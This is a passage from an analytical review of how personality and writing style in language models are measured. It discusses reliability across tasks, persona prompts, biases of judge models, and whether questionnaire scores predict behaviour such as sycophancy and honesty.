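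Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, object that averaging throws away part of what makes a person distinctive. Observers at another summer camp watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child reacted to five situations, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers then compared each reaction with what was normal for that situation. One child was unusually aggressive in speech when an adult gave a warning, but not when another child was friendly. A second child showed the opposite pattern. Mischel and Shoda call these "if... then..." patterns. Children's profiles from two separate sets of occasions had an average correlation of 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, whereas the average would be about zero if the patterns were only noise.

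### What each view would count as a trait in a model

In an invented example, readers rate the warmth of two models' replies from 1 to 5 across two separate batches of customer complaints and two of code reviews.

| | Complaints, batch 1 | Complaints, batch 2 | Code reviews, batch 1 | Code reviews, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

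Warmth is not a trait here by the strict standard that Mischel challenged, because which model is warmer depends on the task. Epstein would compare the overall averages, which are both 3.5, and would need more tasks to find out whether one model is warmer in general. Fleeson would add that Model A's warmth varies more, and that a difference in spread could itself be a trait if it recurred. Mischel and Shoda would note that Model A is warm to people who complain and cool to programmers, that Model B is the reverse, and that both patterns reappear in the second batch.

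A model's style can be consistent when the same prompt is repeated, across different tasks, or over the course of a conversation, and evidence of one kind of consistency is not evidence of the others.

### Between repeated runs

Repeated runs are the easiest test of stability to pass. In Contreras' study, questionnaire answers hardly changed over 30 runs, but rewording or reordering the questions can change such answers.

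In an early experiment, *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) told GPT-3.5 to play one of two characters. The "creative" one was extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open, and the "analytical" one was the opposite on every trait. Each character wrote many personal stories of about 800 words, at a setting that varied the output between runs. A simple classifier using only LIWC's word counts identified the character correctly 98.5% of the time, so the stories differed much more between characters than between runs.

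However, the characters were extreme opposites, and some stories named the trait directly, with phrases like "as an extrovert, I am". The result shows that GPT-3.5 followed a strong instruction repeatedly. For models without such instructions, the closest evidence is Zhao and colleagues' split-half test on work records, but the two halves contained different tasks of the same type rather than repeats of one prompt.

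### Across different tasks

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents the same personality prompts in four kinds of dialogue. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low, and the agent's partner had no assigned personality. In the ice-breaking task, the agent answered casual questions about itself. In the negotiation task, it played an angry buyer who wanted a refund. In the survival task, it had to agree with its partner on which artworks to save from a fire. In the empathy task, it comforted someone.

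The difference in word counts between agents high and low in each trait had the same direction in all four tasks. The table shows the average for the high-trait agents minus the average for the low-trait agents.

| Feature and trait | Ice-breaking | Negotiation | Survival | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words (percentage points), agreeableness | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Swear words (percentage points), conscientiousness | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
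| Words per sentence, extraversion | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The first two rows, and the percentages behind them, are suspiciously even across tasks. In every task, 1.0% of careless agents' words were swear words, and about 10.3% of agreeable agents' words expressed positive emotion. A careless agent would probably not swear exactly as often when comforting a friend as when demanding a refund, nor would an agreeable one use as many happy words in an angry dispute as in small talk. Han and colleagues also rated the dialogues' emotional tone as negative in negotiation and positive in ice-breaking. Their figures for neuroticism seem to have the labels reversed, since they show neurotic agents using fewer negative emotion words than calm ones. These counts are therefore weak evidence of how steady the agents' wording was.

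Other measures changed more with the task. A judge model that rated each dialogue separated high from low agents most clearly in ice-breaking and survival, and less clearly in negotiation and empathy. A trained classifier, which was given the wording but no description of the task, separated them best in ice-breaking and less well in both negotiation and survival. How stable a style appears therefore depends partly on the scorer. The two scorers' results differed on the survival task, perhaps because the judge had information about the agents' goals.

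Han and colleagues conclude that the changes are adaptations to context, like those Fleeson describes in people, rather than inconsistency. The data fit that explanation, but they could also fit a simpler one, that a dispute over a refund leaves any agent little room to show its personality. The weaker differences would then be due to the negotiation rather than the agents. An "if... then..." pattern requires agents to respond differently from one another, and to do so again when someone repeats the test.

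One result looks like such a pattern, though the sample seems small. Extraverted agents reached agreement more often than introverted ones in the survival task (80% against 40%) but less often in negotiation (10% against 20%). All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten dialogues for each kind of agent, so the reversal in negotiation could come from a single dialogue.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, found that simulated people with fixed written profiles acted almost the same in every situation. On all five traits tested, they varied far less than real people who had posted in different parts of Reddit. Harry and Feng also tried a design that first selects an identity to suit the situation, such as parent or employee, and its results were closer to the human data. In neither design did simulated people measurably differ in how they responded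 to particular situations, as Mischel and Shoda found that children do.

A persona prompt can produce a style that carries over from one task to another, and that style may be more rigid than a human personality. As with questionnaires, results for assigned characters are weak evidence of a model's own style.

The evidence for a stable style is weaker in models without personas. The features that Zhao and colleagues kept had a median correlation of 0.49 between types of task. This is higher than the correlations that Mischel reviewed in people, but Zhao and colleagues averaged many runs and discarded the features least consistent across tasks. Diener and Larsen's averaged results in people are a fairer comparison, and they ranged from near zero for feeling sociable to 0.98 for life satisfaction.

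*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) examines a model's internal activity instead of its text, and reports that questions on the same topic activate similar patterns of neurons. This could give a model "if... then..." patterns, since similar situations would trigger similar responses. But the analysis searched for whatever best separates labelled groups, so it was likely to find some separation between topics. Similar activity inside a model also doesn't guarantee a similar style.

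### Over a conversation

A chat model normally takes the conversation so far as input each time it replies, including its partner's words and any personality prompt. The partner's words could therefore shift the model's style away from the prompted personality.

Frisch and Giulianelli tested this by having each character write a story after reading one by the opposite character. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The creative character's writing moved further towards its partner's, with more words for sadness and other negative emotions. Some of this change may reflect content rather than style, because a response to a sad story will probably contain sad words whoever writes it.

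On the questionnaire, the creative character was the more stable of the two, the reverse of the word-count result. It gave much the same answers after writing as before, while the analytical character's scores rose on all five traits. Those scores rose more after writing alone than after reading a partner's story, so the partner can't explain the change.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, studied longer exchanges in which GPT-4o debated topics such as nuclear energy with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek 67B. Each debater's prompt set all five traits high or low. Judge models then read each debater's text and guessed the settings. Three of the judges were more than 90% accurate for agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, but they recognised high levels of these traits much better than low ones. The judges often missed high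 levels of extraversion and neuroticism.

High accuracy on one level of a trait can be misleading. A judge that called every debater agreeable would be right about all the agreeable ones and wrong about the rest, even if it ignored the text. The judges did lean towards different answers, with Qwen 2.5 14B worse than the others at recognising high openness and conscientiousness but better at recognising low levels. Agreement between judges on extraversion, measured by a version of kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.29. It is unclear how much of the failure came from the debaters, who may not have sounded extraverted, and how much from the judges.

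Bhandari and colleagues also inferred the traits from word counts. By this measure, GPT-4o's agreeableness matched its prompt in 52% of cases with DeepSeek, which is close to chance, compared with 68% and 65% with the other two partners. The researchers suggest that the partner changed how GPT-4o expressed itself. But DeepSeek had trouble following the instructions, so those debates may have differed in other ways.

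None of these tests can show whether style drifts over a long conversation. Judging by the word totals, each debate had only eight or nine turns, and the judges scored a debater's text as a whole instead of comparing its beginning with its end. Harry and Feng cite a study in which observers saw less of the assigned persona as long conversations went on. To test a model without a persona, a researcher could score every tenth reply in conversations with a scripted user, using one friendly script and one hostile script. If the style changed only with the hostile user, the cause would be the user's hostility rather than the length of the conversation.

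### How many samples from how many tasks

Epstein's remedy works for models too, but only if the samples come from enough different tasks. Suppose that a judge rates the warmth of many models' replies, and that a researcher subtracts each task's average. Of the remaining variance, 20% reflects how warm each model is overall, 20% reflects how particular models respond to particular tasks, and 60% varies between replies by the same model to the same task. With *t* tasks and *n* samples from each, the reliability of a model's average is:

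reliability = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2/*t* + 0.6/(*tn*))

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, uses a formula of this kind to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models. The percentages here are invented, but when each task's average includes many replies, they imply a correlation between two tasks of 0.5, which is close to the median that Zhao and colleagues found.

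| Tasks | Samples from each task | Total samples | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.83 |

Two samples from each of ten tasks are enough for a reliability of 0.80, but a thousand samples from one task are not. If a model is unusually warm when it plans holidays, it will be unusually warm in all thousand holiday plans, and averaging them won't remove the extra warmth. The earlier estimate that 20 replies give a reliability of 0.83 therefore holds only if every reply comes from a different task. Twenty requests to plan different holidays would probably count as one task, and so might 20 replies from one conversation.

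The number of tasks needed depends on how much models' rankings change between tasks, which can differ widely by measure. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) estimates that, for students completing online reasoning tasks, two of the ratings would need four tasks per student to reach a reliability of 0.70, while a third would need about 22. Adding tasks would improve reliability more than adding raters.

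A model's overall safety score may be unreliable even when it combines many tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four benchmarks in four harnesses. In its analysis of five of those models, 59% of the variance came from differences in how particular models did on particular benchmarks. The reliability of a model's overall score was 0.25, and was projected to reach only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses. With five models, these estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for the 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88). Style may also be more stable than safety.

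Measuring a model's style is easier when only one task matters. A company that wants warm replies to complaints doesn't care whether the model is also warm in code reviews, so the model's particular response to complaints is part of what it wants to measure. In the invented example, 20 replies to complaints would measure the model's warmth in that task with a reliability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/20) = 0.93. To find an "if... then..." pattern, a researcher would need about 20 samples from every task and would have to report each task's average separately.

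## What else a style score may be measuring

Samples from many tasks can make a style score reliable, but they don't establish what it measures. A model could score as agreeable in every task because its prompt includes an instruction to be kind, because the judge model gives almost every text a high score for agreeableness, or because its developer trained it to end each message with an offer of help. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the prompt, the judge or the text and seeing whether the score changes.

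### Trait words in the prompt

A style score is circular when it measures words that the researcher supplied. If a researcher tells a model to be kind and cooperative, the model may write about kindness and cooperation, and a judge will then rate the text as agreeable. That score shows only that the model followed its instructions.

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) gave four models a level from 1 to 5 on one trait, along with definitions of high and low scorers, and had them answer questions in up to five sentences. Human raters highlighted the words that revealed the trait, and 16% of these language patterns came from the prompts. In texts meant to be highly agreeable, the most common nouns were "compassion", "understanding", "empathy", "cooperation" and "kindness", which could almost define the trait.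 The judge model's prompt also defined high and low scorers, so the judge could have succeeded largely by matching words.

*Stories of Your Life as Others* by Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) is the most ambitious study of this kind. It used 290 people's answers to HEXACO, a six-trait questionnaire that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a life-story interview of about 8,000 words. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire for its narrator.

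| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's questionnaire scores and scores inferred from the descriptions | 0.88 |
| People's questionnaire scores and scores inferred from the stories | 0.75 |
| Ten features, such as warmth, in the stories and in the same people's real conversations | 0.08 to 0.27 |

The 0.75 shows that a model can express a detailed description in a long story, and that another company's model can recover it. The description already contained the questionnaire answers in prose, so the 0.75 isn't comparable with the correlation of about 0.3 that researchers typically find for people's ordinary writing. Wigler and colleagues call 0.75 "85% of the human ceiling", since people who take a similar questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, get scores that correlate at about 0.89. But the stories came from a single set of answers, so there was no change over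 time to allow for. The 0.88 for the descriptions is a better ceiling. It also gives 85%, but as a measure of how much of the prompt's content can be recovered from the stories.

To check whether the stories copied the questionnaire, the researchers paired each story sentence with each questionnaire item and divided the number of words the two shared by the number of distinct words across both. No pair exceeded their threshold of 0.7, but this test catches only near-exact copies. For example, "I keep my desk tidy" and "My desk is always tidy" share three of seven distinct words, so they score only 0.43. The researchers also didn't compare the stories with the descriptions, where GPT-4.1 would have found words to repeat.

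In another check, Gemini 3 Flash removed all biographical details from the descriptions, and then it and two other models tried to match each story to the right description out of five. The other two succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the stories contained more than biographical clues. However, the descriptions still contained their trait words. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 95% of the time, probably because it had removed the details itself.

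Of the 90 feature-trait pairs the researchers tested, 54 correlated more strongly in the stories than in the descriptions, which is some evidence against simple copying. GPT-4.1 seems to have turned the descriptions into scenes that displayed the traits more clearly. But the signal was almost entirely in what the narrators talked about. For example, vulnerability in the stories correlated with emotionality at 0.74, while sentence length, word count and paragraph structure had almost no relation to any trait. The study therefore provides little evidence about style in the strict sense.

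The link to real conversations is also weaker than it appears. Wigler and colleagues describe nine of the ten correlations as significant at a corrected threshold of 0.005, but only five of their reported p-values are that low. The descriptions also included facts from those conversations. If someone had talked about a painful divorce, that could have made both the conversation and the story sound vulnerable.

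A researcher who uses personas can reduce circularity by describing a character's history without trait words, then deleting any distinctive words that the model's text shares with the prompt before scoring it. Scoring models without personas is simpler, although a developer's system prompt may still include an instruction to be warm.

### Tools built for human text

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) scored models' essays with a classifier trained on the student essays that Pennebaker and King collected. The classifier estimated whether the writer was high or low on each trait. It was right for 60.8% of the held-out human essays and 64.0% of a separate set of synthetic essays. About half of the student writers are high on each trait, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

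The second figure shows that the classifier doesn't fail completely on machine-written text. But it measures agreement with the labels that came with the synthetic essays, which nobody can check against a questionnaire from the author. If the essays were written to display particular traits, they were probably easier to classify than a model's ordinary replies.

Even 64% accuracy is little help in describing one model. If half of all models were agreeable and the classifier were this accurate for them, a model it labelled agreeable would still have a 36% chance of not being so. Using more essays would not necessarily solve this. A majority vote over 101 essays, each with a 60.8% chance of being classified correctly, would be right about 99% of the time if the errors were independent, but essays by the same model share its vocabulary and training. If the classifier mistakes a habit of polite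 phrasing for agreeableness, it will make the same mistake in most of the essays.

The students and the models also wrote different kinds of text. The students wrote down whatever came to mind, while the models had to argue about whether technology improves relationships, or describe in a diary everything they did yesterday. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may affect the scores. The limits of the students' questionnaires also apply to the classifier. Having people write on the same topics would be a useful check. If the classifier labeled nearly every model agreeable but only half of the people, it might be detecting the way assistants write, and it would be no use for telling models apart.

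The classifier is better suited to comparing versions of the same model, which is how the researchers used it. Among the prompts they tried for extraversion, those with example statements produced the largest difference between extraverted and introverted versions. That could be circular, since the examples give the model phrases to imitate. However, the researchers could match or exceed this difference by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, with no trait words in the prompt. So the model copying words from the prompt can't fully explain changes in the score, although the added pattern may itself make trait words more likely.

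### Biases of judges

People can agree fairly well about the personality in a machine-written text when the model was asked to show a particular trait. In Molchanova and colleagues' study, three people rated each of 288 such texts as low, neutral, high or impossible to judge. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.57 for neuroticism to 0.70 for agreeableness. When people rated ordinary replies for Contreras, agreement on single replies was lower, at 0.18 to 0.43. The two studies used different statistics and traits, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with personality being harder to judge when nobody has asked the model to display it.

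GPT-4 Omni agreed well with Molchanova and colleagues' raters on openness but poorly on neuroticism. On a scale from −2 to 2, its scores differed from the raters' average by 0.44 points for openness and 1.77 for neuroticism. A single accuracy figure for a judge would hide this difference.

Judges may also report a trait too often when they are asked about it. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked five models whether each Big Five trait was present in people's essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Adding a detailed description of the trait to the prompt helped the models recognise texts that had it, but made them worse at recognising texts that didn't. This may be because the prompt described in detail what should count as "present" but gave only a list of adjectives for "absent". Only 13 of 135 experiments met even a low standard for both answers.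 Four of the five models were small, and newer judges may do better.

Reversed questions would expose a judge's bias toward agreeing with the question, as they do in questionnaires. A researcher could ask the judge how extraverted a text sounds and, in a separate prompt, how introverted it sounds. High ratings on both would show the bias.

Another possible bias is the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for it in 12 models that marked student essays on several criteria. The study measured halo as the correlation between a judge's marks on different criteria after a statistical model had allowed for the quality of the essay. On the first set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19 and the trained human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second set, the judges' median was 0.37 and the human figures were 0.53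 and 0.59. The judges therefore seem no more prone to halo than people, though Sunkavalli considers the question open because the result depended heavily on the method of calculation.

Asking for each score separately roughly halved the halo among six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges one criterion at a time for this reason. But when Wigler and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 stories, scoring all the traits together recovered the profiles slightly better (0.75 against 0.71). An overall impression can make a judge more accurate if the traits do go together in the people described. A researcher who wants to know whether a warm model is also orderly should still ask about each trait separately, because a halo would make the two traits look related even if they weren't.

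The evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the name shown as the author of a research proposal changed the judges' scores, but the real author made no significant difference. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of people who didn't know which model had helped produce each piece of work. The judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the people did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Neither study measured personality. Hiding the model's name is easy and should remove the bias caused by labels, which has better support. Contreras also prevented judges from rating models made by their own developer.

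Judges differ in how harshly they score. Sunkavalli's 12 judges had similar correlations with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the marks by 133 points. If something similar happens with warmth ratings, a company that upgrades its judge could conclude that its chatbot has become colder when the chatbot hasn't changed. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five of a judge's ratings also differs from its most common rating of the same text. Averaging repeated ratings reduces that kind of error but doesn't change the judge's harshness, so it wouldn't reveal the company's mistake.

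### Assistant training, length and layout

Developers train most chat models to be considerate, calm and helpful, so these qualities do little to distinguish one assistant from another. Wigler and colleagues had three models tell life stories without assigning them a personality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the narrators' honesty-humility at 4.4 to 4.8 out of 5, while people's questionnaire answers averaged 3.43. Molchanova and colleagues found that several models sounded agreeable even when told to be disagreeable, and most sounded calm when told to be neurotic.

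Adding a second judge may not show how much of the error comes from the judges. In Wigler and colleagues' study, two scoring models had almost identical patterns of error (*r* = 0.994), which the researchers attribute to shared training. But both models scored the same stories, so two unbiased judges would also show the same pattern if the stories did sound too honest and calm. Human ratings of the stories could settle whether the error comes from the stories or the judges.

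Comparing models with one another controls for the politeness they all share, but not for differences in length. Suppose the model that gave the warm answer about passwords adds 125 words of neutral instructions. The answer still contains three warm words, but they now make up 2% of the text instead of 12%. With the norms used earlier, its standardised value for warm words falls from 4 to −1, even though the greeting and the offer of help are as warm as before.

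A judge model may make the opposite mistake and give longer answers higher scores. In Contreras' study, judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People may have allowed for questions that need a long answer. But the judges' responsiveness ratings were only weakly related to length, markup and exclamation marks (0.16 at most).

Layout can also change a score. Bullet points often leave out pronouns and articles, so a system prompt that asks for them could lower a model's score on Zhao and colleagues' Talkative factor. Adjusting statistically for the harness would only partly correct this if some models follow the prompt more strictly than others. Researchers can test the effects of length and layout by removing markup, greetings and closing offers, cutting the replies to similar lengths and scoring them again.

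### Whether a tone that one instruction can change is a trait

A user can make most models sound much colder by adding "Be brief and formal" to the prompt. The original warmth could still reflect a trait, because people also change their tone when asked. If a shop assistant is cheerful because the manager insists on it, psychologists still assume the assistant has some level of extraversion. They would want to know how the assistant behaves when free to choose, and whether some assistants are more cheerful than others under the same manager.

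The second comparison is easier to make with models, because a model's style isn't quite unconstrained even without instructions. Its developer may have added a hidden system prompt, and an empty prompt is only one of many possible settings. In this invented example, three models reply under the same three instructions, and readers rate the warmth of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Model | No instruction | "Be brief" | "Be formal" |
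|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| B | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| C | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Each instruction lowers the warmth of Models A and B by more than a point, but A is always 0.5 points warmer than B. That difference could reflect a trait, even though tone is easy to change. Model C is the coldest of the three when told to be brief and the warmest when told to be formal, so its rank depends on the instruction as well as the model. If most models behaved like C, a warmth score would be worth reporting only with the exact prompt that produced it.

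A real model's starting score can also limit how much an instruction changes it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that models are already high in agreeableness, leaving little room to raise it. A small response to "Be kind" may therefore mean that the model was already near the top of the scale, so researchers should also include an instruction meant to lower agreeableness.

### A design that separates the explanations

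A study that compares models' own styles should start with replies written without personas and under the same system prompt. The tasks should let a model show one trait without another. For example, a friendly user could insist on a false claim, so that a model can disagree warmly or give in coldly. Another user could ask for help with a muddled travel plan, where a model can be orderly but has little reason to be warm. If a judge rates the same models high on both warmth and orderliness in every task, it may be rating general quality.

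The researcher then makes several versions of each reply. In one, a model replaces names, topics and any claims the author makes about itself with neutral placeholders, hiding much of the content but keeping the wording. In another, a model paraphrases the reply in plain language, keeping the content but removing much of the style. Neither of these models should also judge the replies, given how well Gemini did at matching descriptions it had edited. Here are invented warmth ratings for two models.

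| Version of the replies | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Similar length, no markup, greetings or closing offers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| The same, with content masked | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Original, paraphrased in plain language | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

Taking out the greetings and layout removes about a third of the original difference. Masking the content changes little and paraphrasing removes most of the difference, so Model A's warmth is mainly in its wording. The opposite result would have meant that the judges were responding to what Model A said, such as an offer to check the user's work.

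Paraphrasing is an imperfect tool because the paraphrasing model has its own style. *Secret Keepers* (2024) examined people's writing after three language models had rewritten it. Agreeableness was still related to the use of angry words, but the link between openness and long words had disappeared. Using two paraphrasing models would help show which results depend on the choice of model. The agreement between judges and self-reports on responsiveness remains unexplained, and Contreras lists this kind of paraphrase among the tests that nobody has yet applied to it.

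At least three judges from different developers should rate each version, without knowing which model wrote it. They should rate one trait at a time, with some questions reversed, and should not rate models from their own developer. The researcher should also keep a fixed set of replies to rescore whenever a judge is updated. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes between judge versions, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

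Twenty models replying twice to each of ten tasks would produce 400 replies, or 1,600 texts in the four versions. Three judges rating three traits would produce at most 14,400 ratings, before any reversed questions. People can't easily rate that many, but three people could each rate 100 of the original replies. If the judges consistently rate one model as warmer than these people do, the researcher should correct the judges' scores or leave that model out of the ranking.

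## Whether either kind of score predicts what a model does

A company that uses a model to handle refunds may care less about how warm the model is than about whether it gives in when a customer demands a refund that company policy forbids. A personality score would be useful if it predicted this. Researchers have tested such predictions more often for questionnaires than for writing style, and questionnaire scores have mostly predicted behavior poorly.

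### Big Five scores and behaviour in experiments

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire about self-regulation, and tasks adapted from psychology experiments. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Behaviour | What the model did | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
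| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones | Willingness to turn over more cards |
| Social bias | Matched words for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Preference for one group |
| Honesty | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice | Whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether the two ratings agreed |
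| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after reading a user's opposing view | Switching to the user's view |

The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a task. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with 50% for guessing.

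The 52% is the more damaging figure. In people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. If the true correlation in a model were also 0.20, a simple analysis of the 27 runs collected for each condition would find a significant link only 17% of the time, but about 99% of those significant links would be in the right direction. The links in models therefore don't seem to be the ones psychologists find in people. Some may not be real, because the 27 runs differed only in temperature, random seed and default system prompt, and similar runs can make a chance pattern look significant.

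Han and colleagues calculated each model's result by comparing its runs with one another. A model's agreeableness probably changes little between runs, so there may have been almost no difference to predict. A more agreeable model could still be more sycophantic than a less agreeable one. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose links between traits and behavior matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance (82%). With 12 models, at least one would do this by luck about a quarter of the time.

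### Questions about one specific behaviour

Most of the same researchers later argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) that the Big Five was the wrong measure for predicting what a model does. They point out that people's stated intentions about a specific act predict it much better than broad traits do, correlating with the act at about 0.47. They therefore wrote questions about specific intentions for risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For example, they asked whether a model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game, instead of asking whether it was cautious, as a Big Five questionnaire might.

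The researchers tested 11 models. When a model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, its answers and its behaviour correlated at an average of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. The 0.40 average falls to 0.25 if it includes implicit bias, which the researchers left out because their theory covers only deliberate behaviour.

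The table compares these results with the results when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The last column shows how similarly a model behaved in the two set-ups under matching settings.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
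| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The results for separate conversations matter more to the company with the refunds, because it would question the model before deploying it. For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared in separate conversations. The models' answers stayed fairly consistent (0.59), but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the behaviour. A model that has just rated a statement about standing by its own opinion still has that statement in its prompt when a user disagrees, and it can act as a weak instruction.

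Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, probably because training had already set its level. When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to show more bias afterwards, so taking its answers at face value would have been misleading.

The strongest evidence that self-reports predict behavior is for honesty, but the researchers call it provisional. The honesty task also relies on the model's ratings of its own confidence. If some settings lead a model to give higher numbers in general, its questionnaire answers and its task score could rise together without either being good evidence of how honest it is with users.

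The correlations that remained came from only a few models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

These correlations also compare runs of one model, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether the model with the highest self-reported restraint is also the most restrained in practice. Contreras compared different models and found that even a questionnaire written for language models barely predicted how people rated the models' replies.

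### Questionnaires turned into situations

Another way to bring a questionnaire closer to behaviour is to replace its statements with situations. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items into TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In one question, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers favour company and two favour solitude.

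The new format reduced refusals and the effect of option order. When models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the items in the Big Five Inventory but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 62% of answers on the inventory and 34% on TRAIT.

The models' answers also depended on the situation. The researchers wrote five situations for each description of a trait, such as a preference for sociable hobbies. For agreeableness, models split three to two between high and low answers in 52% of cases, compared with 62.5% expected from coin tosses. They gave the same kind of answer in all five situations only 12% of the time, compared with 6% for coin tosses. For narcissism, that figure was 61%, probably because models rarely choose a narcissistic answer in any situation.

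TRAIT still records what a model selects from a list. Two psychologists distinguished its high-trait from its low-trait answers with 97.5% accuracy, which is good evidence that the options mean what they should, but not that a model would act with a real user as its selected answers describe.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models' questionnaire answers with their free-text advice. The researchers reworded 155 questionnaire statements as general advice, such as trying to see things from the viewpoint of someone who has upset you. They produced 2,262 situations from these statements, and three people checked that each situation tested the statement it was based on. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it,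 while everyone the researchers asked preferred to wait.

The main comparison used only situations on which people disagreed, so that models couldn't just pick an obviously correct answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because there is no reason to equate the middle of a rating scale with recommending the impulsive option half the time. A model could rate itself 3 out of 7, recommend the impulsive option 55% of the time, and still be less impulsive than every other model.

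The rankings are better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't give more advice reflecting that trait. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably predict the matching advice, and for several traits the relationship was negative. The situations came directly from the statements, so the vagueness of broad traits can't explain this failure.

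The advice gives a buyer only limited evidence of how a model will act, for two reasons. Taubenfeld and colleagues required each model to choose one of two actions in at most two sentences, because models otherwise tended to recommend both. Also, a model that tells a user to book a trip on impulse might be careful with the company's money.

### When a prompt sets the personality

A developer may want to change a model's behaviour rather than predict it, for instance by giving it a persona. Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona and tested which scores could be used to detect it. In the result they highlight, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used the persona by about 52. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67).

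The persona sometimes affected sycophancy. Across three versions of the persona prompt, the multiplier ranged from 0.95 to 1.38, and some results were significant. But the persona clearly changed the model's self-description far more than its behaviour. The questionnaire was also an easier test, since the model could score as agreeable by repeating its prompt. To become more sycophantic, it had to infer that an agreeable character would abandon a moral opinion because a user disagreed, and many agreeable people wouldn't.

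Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap when they used 30 detailed characters. The characters generally made models' answers more consistent between conversations, but if a model's answers had failed to predict its behaviour in separate conversations, adding the characters did not change that.

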